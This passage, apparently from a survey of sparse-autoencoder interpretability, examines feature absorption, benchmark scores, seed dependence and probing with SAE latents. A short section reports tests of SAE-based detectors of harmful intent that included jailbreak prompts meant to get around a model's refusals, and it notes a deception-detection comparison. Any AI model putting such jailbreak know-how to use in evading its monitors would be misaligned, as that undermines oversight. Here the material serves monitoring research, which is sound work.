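No SAE matched the probes' average F1. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have precise latents that missed many cases, while those with a high L0 had latents that caught most cases but also fired on many other tokens. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0 and others at around 30 to 50. Tuning an SAE's sparsity to get a good latent for one concept may therefore worsen the latent for another.

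### The silent latent on "short"

Low recall alone doesn't establish absorption, so Chanin and colleagues looked for the missing direction in one SAE. The SAE was trained on layer 3 and had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, was active instead.

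The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its value multiplied by this cosine, so the two latents contribute about the same amount:

$$1 \times 0.6 \;\approx\; 5 \times 0.12$$

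Someone who looked only at the cosines would probably dismiss latent 1085 as unrelated to spelling.

To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ran two ablations. They measured how strongly the model favors the correct letter $y$ over the other 25. If $g[l]$ is the model's raw score, or *logit*, for the letter $l$, the measure is

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

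They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activation, so that only the ablation could change the output. When they set latent 1085 to zero, $m$ fell by more than 6, which makes S about 400 times less likely relative to the geometric mean of the other letters' probabilities. No other latent had an effect close to this size, and most of the effects were well below 0.5.

This first ablation leaves another explanation open. Latent 1085 also identifies the word, and later layers might look up the spelling of "short" once they know which word it is. So in the second ablation, the researchers first removed the probe direction $p$ from the latent's decoder direction $d$:

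$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

Ablating what remained had no significant effect on the answer. The removed part makes up only about 1.4% of the direction's squared length ($0.12^2$) but accounts for nearly all of the latent's effect on spelling.

Together, the two ablations show that the activation for "short" contains the direction that marks other S words, that the model uses this direction to answer, and that the SAE has assigned it to the latent for one word. These points could only be assumed in the toy models. The result is good evidence of absorption in the strict sense, although it concerns one token in one SAE.

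Another experiment suggests that absorption affects attempts to control a model. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for the true letter to zero and gave the latent for a random other letter its usual value. In layers 7 to 9, edits with the best SAEs substantially shifted the model towards the new letter, but they worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Editing worked better with the narrower SAEs. Absorption would explain the uneven results, because switching off the "starts with S" latent can't remove a direction that another latent supplies. The researchers did not test this explanation.

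### Counting absorbed tokens

To measure how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues first had to distinguish it from ordinary splitting, such as having one latent for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L". They trained sparse probes with 1 to 15 latents and counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. For L in one layer-0 SAE, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, no added latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

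The procedure then has four steps for each letter:

1. Take the main latents, meaning the best one and any that the splitting test adds.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on those tokens with *integrated gradients*, a method that approximates the effect of removing a latent from the model's gradients.
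4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The *absorption rate* is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens as starting with S, the main latents do not activate on 200 of them, and 120 of those 200 pass the test's last step. The absorption rate is 12%, while the main latents miss 20% of the tokens. The other 80 misses may come from a badly placed threshold, or from absorption that the test is too strict to count.

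Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, as the theory predicts. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

To check whether absorption was specific to Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU SAEs, the researchers trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They also trained TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption appeared in these SAEs too. The L1 SAEs explained 77% to 83% of the variance in Qwen's activations and 74% to 89% in Llama's, so an SAE can score fairly high on this measure of coverage and still absorb features. The researchers trained too few of these SAEs to establish which type absorbs least.

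### What the absorption rate leaves out

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the results don't seem to depend much on the exact values. They report that the splitting threshold could range from 0.01 to 0.05, and the required lead in ablation effect from 0.5 to 3.0. Comparing the correct letter with the strongest wrong letter, rather than the average of all wrong letters, produced almost the same curve and slightly higher rates.

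The cosine threshold is weak evidence by itself, since roughly one latent in nine would exceed 0.025 by chance. Chanin and colleagues use it only as a quick filter to remove latents that clearly don't align with the probe, and the strong evidence comes from the ablation.

The ablation also makes the measure unusable in the last third of the model. Around layer 18, Gemma 2 2B copies the word's first letter to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. After that, changing the word's activation has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not a latent has absorbed the letter. The researchers therefore report rates only for layers 0 to 17, although they expect absorption to continue in later layers.

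The absorption rate leaves out two kinds of absorption. If two latents share the missing direction, neither may lead the other by enough to be counted. If the main latent still fires weakly, as in the toy models with partial absorption, the token is never tested. Chanin and colleagues consider the rate a conservative baseline that probably underestimates absorption.

The rate may also underestimate the share of cases that a first-letter latent misses in running text, because it counts each token in the vocabulary once, however often that token appears. Common words are more likely than rare ones to have their own latents, so latents for common words may also be more likely to absorb the first-letter feature.

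### The SAEBench version

Chanin and colleagues inspected latents by hand and found cases of absorption that the original measure missed. In some SAEs, most cases involved a weakly active main latent, several absorbing latents, or both, so the original rate could seriously understate the problem. They outlined a measure without ablation, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) later turned the idea into a standard score in *SAEBench*.

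The new score replaces the ablation with a calculation on the SAE's output. If latent $i$ has the value $z_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$, its contribution along the probe direction is $c_i = z_i\,d_i \cdot p$. The score applies when the probe classifies the token correctly and the main latents together contribute less than the activation itself has along $p$. It is then the share of the SAE's contribution that comes from other latents:

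$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

It is zero on all other tokens, and the final figure is the average over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues publish 1 minus this average, so a higher number is better.

A token such as "short", on which the main latent does not fire, scores 1 if another latent supplies the whole direction. The score also measures partial absorption. In the toy model where the parent's latent fired at 0.22 and the child's latent supplied the other 0.78 of the parent direction, the score would be 0.78, while the original rate would count that case as no absorption.

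The calculation works at any layer, including those where ablation has no effect, but unlike ablation, it provides no evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction.

The score also depends on which latents may count as absorbing. The settings that Karvonen and colleagues list count every latent with a positive contribution, however small its cosine with the probe, so chance overlaps could add up. Suppose 60 other latents are active, each as strongly as a healthy main latent, and their cosines with the probe are no larger than expected by chance. About 30 would contribute positively, for a total of around 0.5, compared with 0.6 from the main latent. A token that met the score's conditions would then score about 0.45 without any real absorption. This problem should get worse as more latents become active, yet Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at a higher L0. Chance overlap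 may inflate the scores, but it doesn't explain how they change with sparsity.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports stricter settings for the benchmark, with at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1. The cosine limit excludes nearly all chance overlaps, but it would also exclude many real absorbing latents, because Chanin and colleagues found that these typically have cosines of 0.05 to 0.15. Latent 1085, with a cosine of 0.12, would only just qualify.

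Additional cut-offs can change which letters are tested. *Tree SAE* (2026) keeps the 0.03 threshold for splitting but accepts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. This avoids counting a letter that the SAE never learned as a case of absorption. It could also exclude the worst cases of absorption, because a latent that loses most of its tokens to other latents has a low F1. In the toy calculation where absorption reduced recall to 10%, F1 was only about 0.18.

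Absorption figures from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the original measure gives a share of tokens, while the benchmark averages a fraction across tokens. The benchmark also returns separate figures for splitting and for how well a single latent detects each letter. Chanin and colleagues reported these figures alongside the absorption score in *Feature Hedging*.

Karvonen and colleagues confirmed the main trends with the new score. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption worsened as the dictionaries grew, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and decreased as L0 rose. But they trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones may have been less fully trained.

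They also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. As width increased, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability consistently improved, while absorption got worse. Anyone who chose among these SAEs by their coverage figures would tend to pick the ones whose first-letter latents have lost the most to absorption.

The pattern was different in Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a model represents concepts like spelling less robustly, which would make the test less informative. First-letter scores therefore depend on both the SAE and how well the model represents spelling.

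### Whether spelling is a special case

First letters are an unusual concept, and results about them may not extend to concepts such as sarcasm or deception. Chanin and colleagues argue that absorption is not caused by anything specific to letters. Their toy models and proof require only a common feature that is present whenever a rarer one is, and many ordinary pairs of concepts are related this way. Karvonen and colleagues cite pigs and mammals, red and colour, and India and Asia.

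The reply gives a good reason to expect absorption elsewhere, but not at the same rate. The word "short" starts with S in every context, so the latent for that word can always supply the letter direction without error. Most concepts depend more on context. For example, a text that mentions a surgeon is often about medicine, but it may be about the surgeon's holiday. In the toy models, a few such exceptions were enough to keep the parent latent partly active. Absorption of context-dependent concepts may therefore be mostly partial, which lowers recall less but is also harder to detect.

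Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment that offers some support for absorption outside spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first, and it broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A latent for one person can therefore contain general directions that have nothing to do with spelling. Absorption also requires that the general latents for Germans and physicists don't activate on Einstein, which the decomposition can't establish.

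The July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* tested recall more directly on Claude 3 Sonnet, using well-known latents from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, including ones for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 passages of 128 tokens and rated from 0 to 10 how relevant the concept was to each passage. The researchers then checked whether the latent fired anywhere in the passages rated most relevant.

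The latents mostly did not activate on passages that Claude had rated highly, even though a single active token anywhere in a passage would have counted as a detection. The brain-science latent missed a passage about molecules that inhibit the growth of nerve fibres (rated 10), and the tourist-attraction latent missed a description of Angkor Wat (rated 9).

Other latents filled some of these gaps. One tended to fire near the word "brain", often where the brain-science latent did not. Another, which responds to accounts of the history of tourist attractions, fired in every passage that scored 9 or more for that concept. The researchers concluded that the recall of one latent doesn't show how well the whole SAE represents a concept. But they could not find a set of interpretable latents that accounted for all the clear cases, and they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

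These results show that poor recall extends well beyond spelling, but not that absorption causes it. The researchers had no probe to confirm that the missed passages contained the same direction, and no ablation to show which latent had taken it over. The labels may also have been too broad. For example, a latent labelled "brain sciences" might represent only research on minds and behaviour, so it would be right not to activate on a passage about molecules in nerve tissue.

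The August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes the same problem. A "flower" latent, for instance, might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. To measure this, the researchers had a model write pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible except that only one involved a given concept. They looked for latents that fired on just one sentence of a pair, then asked Claude to predict which sentence it was, using examples of text that activates the latent. They attribute failures to either the latents or the labels, but can't tell from the test which is responsible.

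Researchers have since extended the first-letter test to families of related concepts, and others have looked for absorption in hierarchies unrelated to spelling. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that latents can generally be grouped into sensible hierarchies but often don't fire consistently with them, and identifies absorption as a central reason. It adds that a "soft" form of absorption can remain even when a latent no longer switches off completely. The original absorption rate would not count those cases.

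## Comparisons across dictionary sizes and training runs

We can't say what share of a model's features a dictionary has found without knowing how many features the model has. Researchers can count only latents, and that count depends on how finely the dictionary divides the model's activations. For example, Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent split into three latents that together apparently covered no wider a range of text than the original.

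Feature splitting can raise a coverage figure considerably even when the dictionary covers no new concepts. Suppose 60 of a dictionary's 100 latents are interpretable. A wider dictionary splits those 60 into 150 narrower latents, all interpretable, and leaves the other 40 unchanged. The interpretable share rises from 60% to 150/190, or 79%. If the wider dictionary had instead kept the original 100 latents and added 20 interpretable ones for missing concepts, the share would have risen only to 80/120, or 67%.

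### Moving latents between dictionaries

A wider dictionary may both split old latents and find new concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by *stitching*, or moving latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one trained on the same layer. They call a latent *novel* if adding it lowers the reconstruction error, which means it carries information that the narrow SAE lacked. If adding it raises the error, the reconstruction now includes the same information twice. They call this a *reconstruction* latent, and it should replace similar latents in the narrow SAE rather than be added alongside them.

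Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrow SAE. For GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the wide SAE were novel relative to a narrow SAE with 768 latents. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the narrow SAE's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, while the wide SAE's error was 13% higher.

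Adding all the novel latents lowered the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%. The wide SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrow SAE's original error, so roughly half of its advantage seems to come from information that the narrow SAE missed altogether. The number of novel latents is less certain because it depends on the cutoff. For two Gemma SAEs, Leask and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.7 after exploring the data.

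Replacing latents in the narrow SAE with their counterparts from the wide one usually reduced the number of active latents. Some replacements each resembled several of the narrow SAE's latents. This suggests that the wide SAE had learned mixtures of simpler concepts, as the sparsity penalty encourages.

To look for such mixtures, they trained a second SAE, or *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The parts were often easy to interpret, as with the "Einstein" latent. The direction for rugby combined parts for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, a language model correctly picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

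The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the rest may be specific to each latent, in which case the "Einstein" latent contains something that its shared components don't capture. The experiment is good evidence that latents in a wide dictionary share components, but weaker evidence that they consist entirely of shared components.

### The same data with a different random seed

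Two dictionaries of the same width can also differ. An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the seed.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one to maximise their average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

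After nine runs with different seeds, the list of latents was still far from complete. About 35% of the latents in an average run had no match in any of the other eight. The nine runs together must therefore contain at least $9 \times 0.35 + 0.65 = 3.8$ times as many distinct latents as one run, so a single run holds at most about 26% of the latents found so far. The share unique to one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

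Latents found in more runs had better labels on average, but some of the unmatched ones were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.87, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to something else, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other SAE would probably not have found this latent.

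Leask and colleagues found much closer agreement than Paulo and Belrose did, with 94% of latents matching between GPT-2 SAEs of the same width. They compared only decoder directions, and their SAEs used an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty and less in wider dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect of SAE type more precisely. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in the other 95. They call a latent *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%. They repeated the measurement for other types of SAE:

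| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Among these SAEs, the one with the highest explained variance has the fewest stable latents. But at an explained variance of 90.2%, 60% of JumpReLU latents were stable, compared with 50% of TopK latents, so the trade-off isn't strict. Longer training made latents more stable at first, but about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

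Unstable latents contribute little to the usual scores. They fired less often than stable ones, and switching off a set of them lowered explained variance far less than switching off a set of stable latents a quarter the size. Their labels more often described word fragments or punctuation. Seed dependence is therefore less worrying when summarizing typical text than when searching for rare concepts.

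Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same structure. If several related features lie in a plane, many pairs of directions can describe that plane, and each run may produce a different pair. They planted 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run also spanned much the same directions as those of other runs.

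The GPT-2 result is less specific than the planted one. The unstable latents in GPT-2 span the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so the shared region is much too large to identify particular concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

Stability across runs is a useful check because it almost disappeared when Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though labels for those SAEs could score well. But a stable latent can still miss cases. In the toy models, absorption comes from the training objective, so different seeds would tend to reproduce the same gaps. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains the differences between runs, partly because allowing more active latents usually reduces absorption, but in their runs it reduced the overlap.

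### Dividing one latent among several counterparts

Under a cutoff such as 0.7, two latents either match or don't. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how much of one latent corresponds to each latent in another dictionary. It uses *optimal transport*, a method for finding the most efficient way to move material from one set of places to another.

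The material here is a latent's *energy*, the average of its squared value, as a share of the dictionary's total. Moving energy between latents costs more if they rarely fire together. If $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the values of latents in the two dictionaries, the cost is

$$c_{jk} = 2\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_jz_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}\right)$$

The cost of moving energy between two latents is 0 if their values are always proportional and 2 if they never fire together. A transport plan specifies the amount $P_{jk}$ to move from latent $j$ in the first dictionary to latent $k$ in the second, so that all the energy of each latent in the first dictionary is moved and each latent in the second receives its own share. The method chooses the plan that minimizes the total cost plus a small term that favors spreading the energy out. The fraction of latent $j$ that corresponds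 to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}$ divided by the energy of $j$.

Suppose a base64 latent splits into three latents that divide its energy equally and never fire together. Each one's firing pattern has a similarity of only $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ with the original's, so none would count as a match at a cutoff of 0.7. The transport plan assigns a third of the original's energy to each new latent, which accounts for all of that energy.

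Absorption produces a different pattern. For the faithful and absorbing dictionaries in the earlier example with one parent and one child, the plan without the spreading term is as follows:

| Latent in the faithful dictionary | Sent to the absorbing parent latent | Sent to the absorbing child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 80% | 20% |
| Child | 0% | 100% |

The 20% is the absorbed fraction, which equals the recall that the parent latent loses. A pure split could also divide the parent's energy 80 to 20, but the narrower latent would then receive energy only from the parent. The absorbing child latent instead receives half its energy from the parent and half from the child.

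Suvorikova and colleagues prove these results for small groups of latents in isolation. In a full dictionary, every latent competes for the same energy, so a 20% transfer wouldn't by itself establish absorption. They also compare only SAEs of the same width, trained with different seeds, so they haven't yet measured splitting between narrow and wide dictionaries.

The experiments show how uneven a match can be. In two 64-latent SAEs for a very small model trained on children's stories, one latent in each responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The matching plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that was only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The first latent therefore corresponds almost entirely to part of the second.

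In larger SAEs for three models, the lowest-energy latents together held about 10% of the total energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost. The highest-energy latents held half the energy but accounted for only 16% to 29% of the transport cost. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents fire rarely, and it suggests that two dictionaries can explain similar amounts of variance while disagreeing about many of their less active latents.

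### Several valid levels of detail

Splitting and seed dependence are faults only if there is one correct list of features. A researcher may want broad latents for some tasks and narrow ones for others. Leask and colleagues accept this and recommend trying several widths for each task. In their tests with single-latent probes on GPT-2, the best width depended on the dataset. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe feature discovery as a search for "useful ways of cutting up the activation space".

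This argument is a good defence of SAEs as tools for exploration. It also implies that a coverage figure needs a stated list of concepts at a stated level of detail. Otherwise, a different dictionary width or seed would change the denominator. The argument doesn't excuse absorption, because nobody would choose "words that start with S, except 'short'" as a level of detail.

Fragments of this kind also occur in vision models, where people can see them. A vision model divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs often spread a concept such as grass over several latents. A map of where one of these latents fires has holes inside the region it should cover.

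They attribute this partly to the training objective, which treats each patch separately. Shuffling the patches would leave the loss unchanged, so the objective does not favor a latent that covers a whole region over one that covers scattered pieces. Mencattini and colleagues added a term that favors using the same latents for neighboring patches, along with a second group of latents for local detail.

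They tested this on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, using photographs in which people had marked the objects and surfaces. They took the best latent for each class and expressed its F1 as a percentage of a linear probe's. For TopK, the average rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, while reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine detail. The marked regions are mostly continuous, so this test favors a method that encourages continuous maps. Even so, the SAE with better reconstruction had worse detectors for the concepts people had marked.

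### The case for a true unit

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a correct list of features does exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$ *atomic features*, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can represent every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents at a time. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents can represent every activation exactly only if it sometimes uses at least $2K$ latents at once.

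They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature should still recover the most common ones if it can use the right number of latents per input. Differences between dictionaries would then come mostly from rarer features. Under this theory, many latents in a narrow SAE should persist in all wider ones, and a parent latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough.

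Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. At a cosine cutoff of 0.7, about 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every wider SAE. When they trained SAEs of one size on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. The median for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, was 1%.

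The persistence result is strong evidence that widening a dictionary does not simply break every latent into smaller pieces. It is weaker evidence about recall, because absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction unchanged. Peng and colleagues also compared firing patterns and found that 60% to 66% of latents persisted with a correlation of at least 0.7. But if a rare latent that is either on or off loses half its cases and gains no others, its correlation with the original is still about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. A latent could therefore miss nearly half of its original cases and still count as persistent.

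They tested recall directly with a latent for texts that start with "a". The table gives its recall on three groups of these texts:

| Width | Texts starting "ab" | Texts starting "ap" | Texts starting "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on these cases in place of the general "a" latent, and their decoder directions contained part of the "a" direction. At 131,072 latents, the general latent again fired on nearly all of the cases, alongside the specific latents.

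The drop in the middle may be due to the limit on active latents rather than to width. The SAE with 2,048 latents could have 32 active per text, while the largest could have 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs the same limit as the largest, the drop disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This fits the finding of Karvonen and colleagues that absorption decreases as L0 rises. The result also means the experiment doesn't show that widening a dictionary alone would bring parent latents back.

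The result seems to contradict Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another one does, but the two theories use different objectives. Dorrell's L1 penalty applies to all activity, so absorption always lowers it. Peng and colleagues only cap the number of active latents, so using fewer than the maximum doesn't improve the objective. They also assume that a child feature is sometimes much stronger than its parent. An absorbing parent latent would then need a negative value to keep the reconstruction exact, which SAEs don't allow.

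It isn't known whether features inside a language model meet these conditions, and Peng and colleagues suggest its internal activations as a natural next test. Even if the features do meet them, the theory doesn't give the total number of atomic features, which is unknown and, according to Peng and colleagues, probably very large. Researchers could therefore count the latents that persist across widths, but couldn't say what share of the atomic features those latents represent.

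## Tests of latents as detectors of known concepts

To detect harmful requests to a model, a few latents that fire on them and on little else would be enough, even if the dictionary were incomplete or another training run would not reproduce it. Researchers can test such latents on labelled examples and compare them with a linear probe trained on the same activations. The probe usually does better, but it is less clear why.

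### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 text datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet is happy. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the activation at the last token. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on these activations, from logistic regression (a standard linear probe) to a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on those latents alone.

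They scored every classifier by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it is lenient about missed cases. If a latent is either on or off, and fires on a share $r$ of the positive examples and $f$ of the negative ones, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r-f}{2}$$

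A latent that never fires wrongly but misses 40% of its cases therefore scores 0.80.

With so many SAEs available, one of them will often beat the baselines by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

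The researchers expected SAE probes to do better when training data were poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents has less noise to fit. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 95 to 5, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes did not do meaningfully better on average in any of these conditions.

They also trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, some in another language. Logistic regression generally generalized better than the SAE probes. In one task, detecting whether a text contains the phrase "living room", a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. It did not fire on the French phrase. The label doesn't indicate this gap, but the gap isn't necessarily due to absorption, since the latent may correctly represent only the English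 phrase.

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole text, SAE probes beat them on 8.7% of datasets.

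SAE latents did have an advantage on a dataset with many wrong labels. In a sample from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or not, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and both did considerably better than logistic regression. This makes sense because the SAE learned the latent without the labels, so it could not learn their mistakes. The result depends on the three models being right about grammar, but it suggests that latents could be useful when good labels are hard to get.

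Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs in practice because they mostly use clean labels and data similar to the training set. This is a fair concern about many of the 113 datasets. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tested noisy labels and unfamiliar data, and SAE probes had no general advantage in either case.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

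In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on a concept more relevant to safety, whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, text meant to get around a model's refusal to help. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as a word count. The test set used jailbreaks and innocuous requests that did not appear in training.

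An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but scored lower on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite from a good SAE.

The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text rather than conversations. Fine-tuning them on the chat model's own conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, so part of the gap came from the SAEs' training data.

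Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation. The table shows how much AUC this probe lost:

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction seems to preserve all the information the probe uses. On unfamiliar prompts, AUC falls from nearly 1 to about 0.95 or 0.96. Testing the reconstruction only on data like the training set would have missed nearly all of this loss. Absorption alone can't explain the loss, because it moves a direction from one latent to another without removing it from the reconstruction.

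The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research less priority, partly because of these results and partly because of similar ones from other groups. For example, Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tests a different claim. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, a classifier built on a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but such a large gap implies that the SAE did not find the right concepts. Both points have merit, because losing to a probe is by itself weak evidence about an SAE, but whatever the reason, a single latent that can't fit the training data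 is a poor detector of harmful intent.

### Information spread over many latents

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (2026) separates what a whole dictionary contains from what one latent detects. Boltz-1 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its trunk processes the sequence, and its diffusion module generates the atom positions. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on both parts, then looked for concepts such as the helix and the strand, two common shapes that stretches of a protein take.

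At the trunk's output, a probe on the raw activations had an F1 of 0.85 for helices, and the best single latent had 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. Across the structural concepts, the best latent scored 0.12 to 0.32 below the probe. But a probe on all the latents reached about 97% of the raw probe's F1 in the trunk, and about 82% in the diffusion module.

If the 97% average holds for strands, the all-latent probe would score about 0.80. Only 0.02 of the 0.31 gap would then come from information the SAE lost, and the other 0.29 from relying on one latent.

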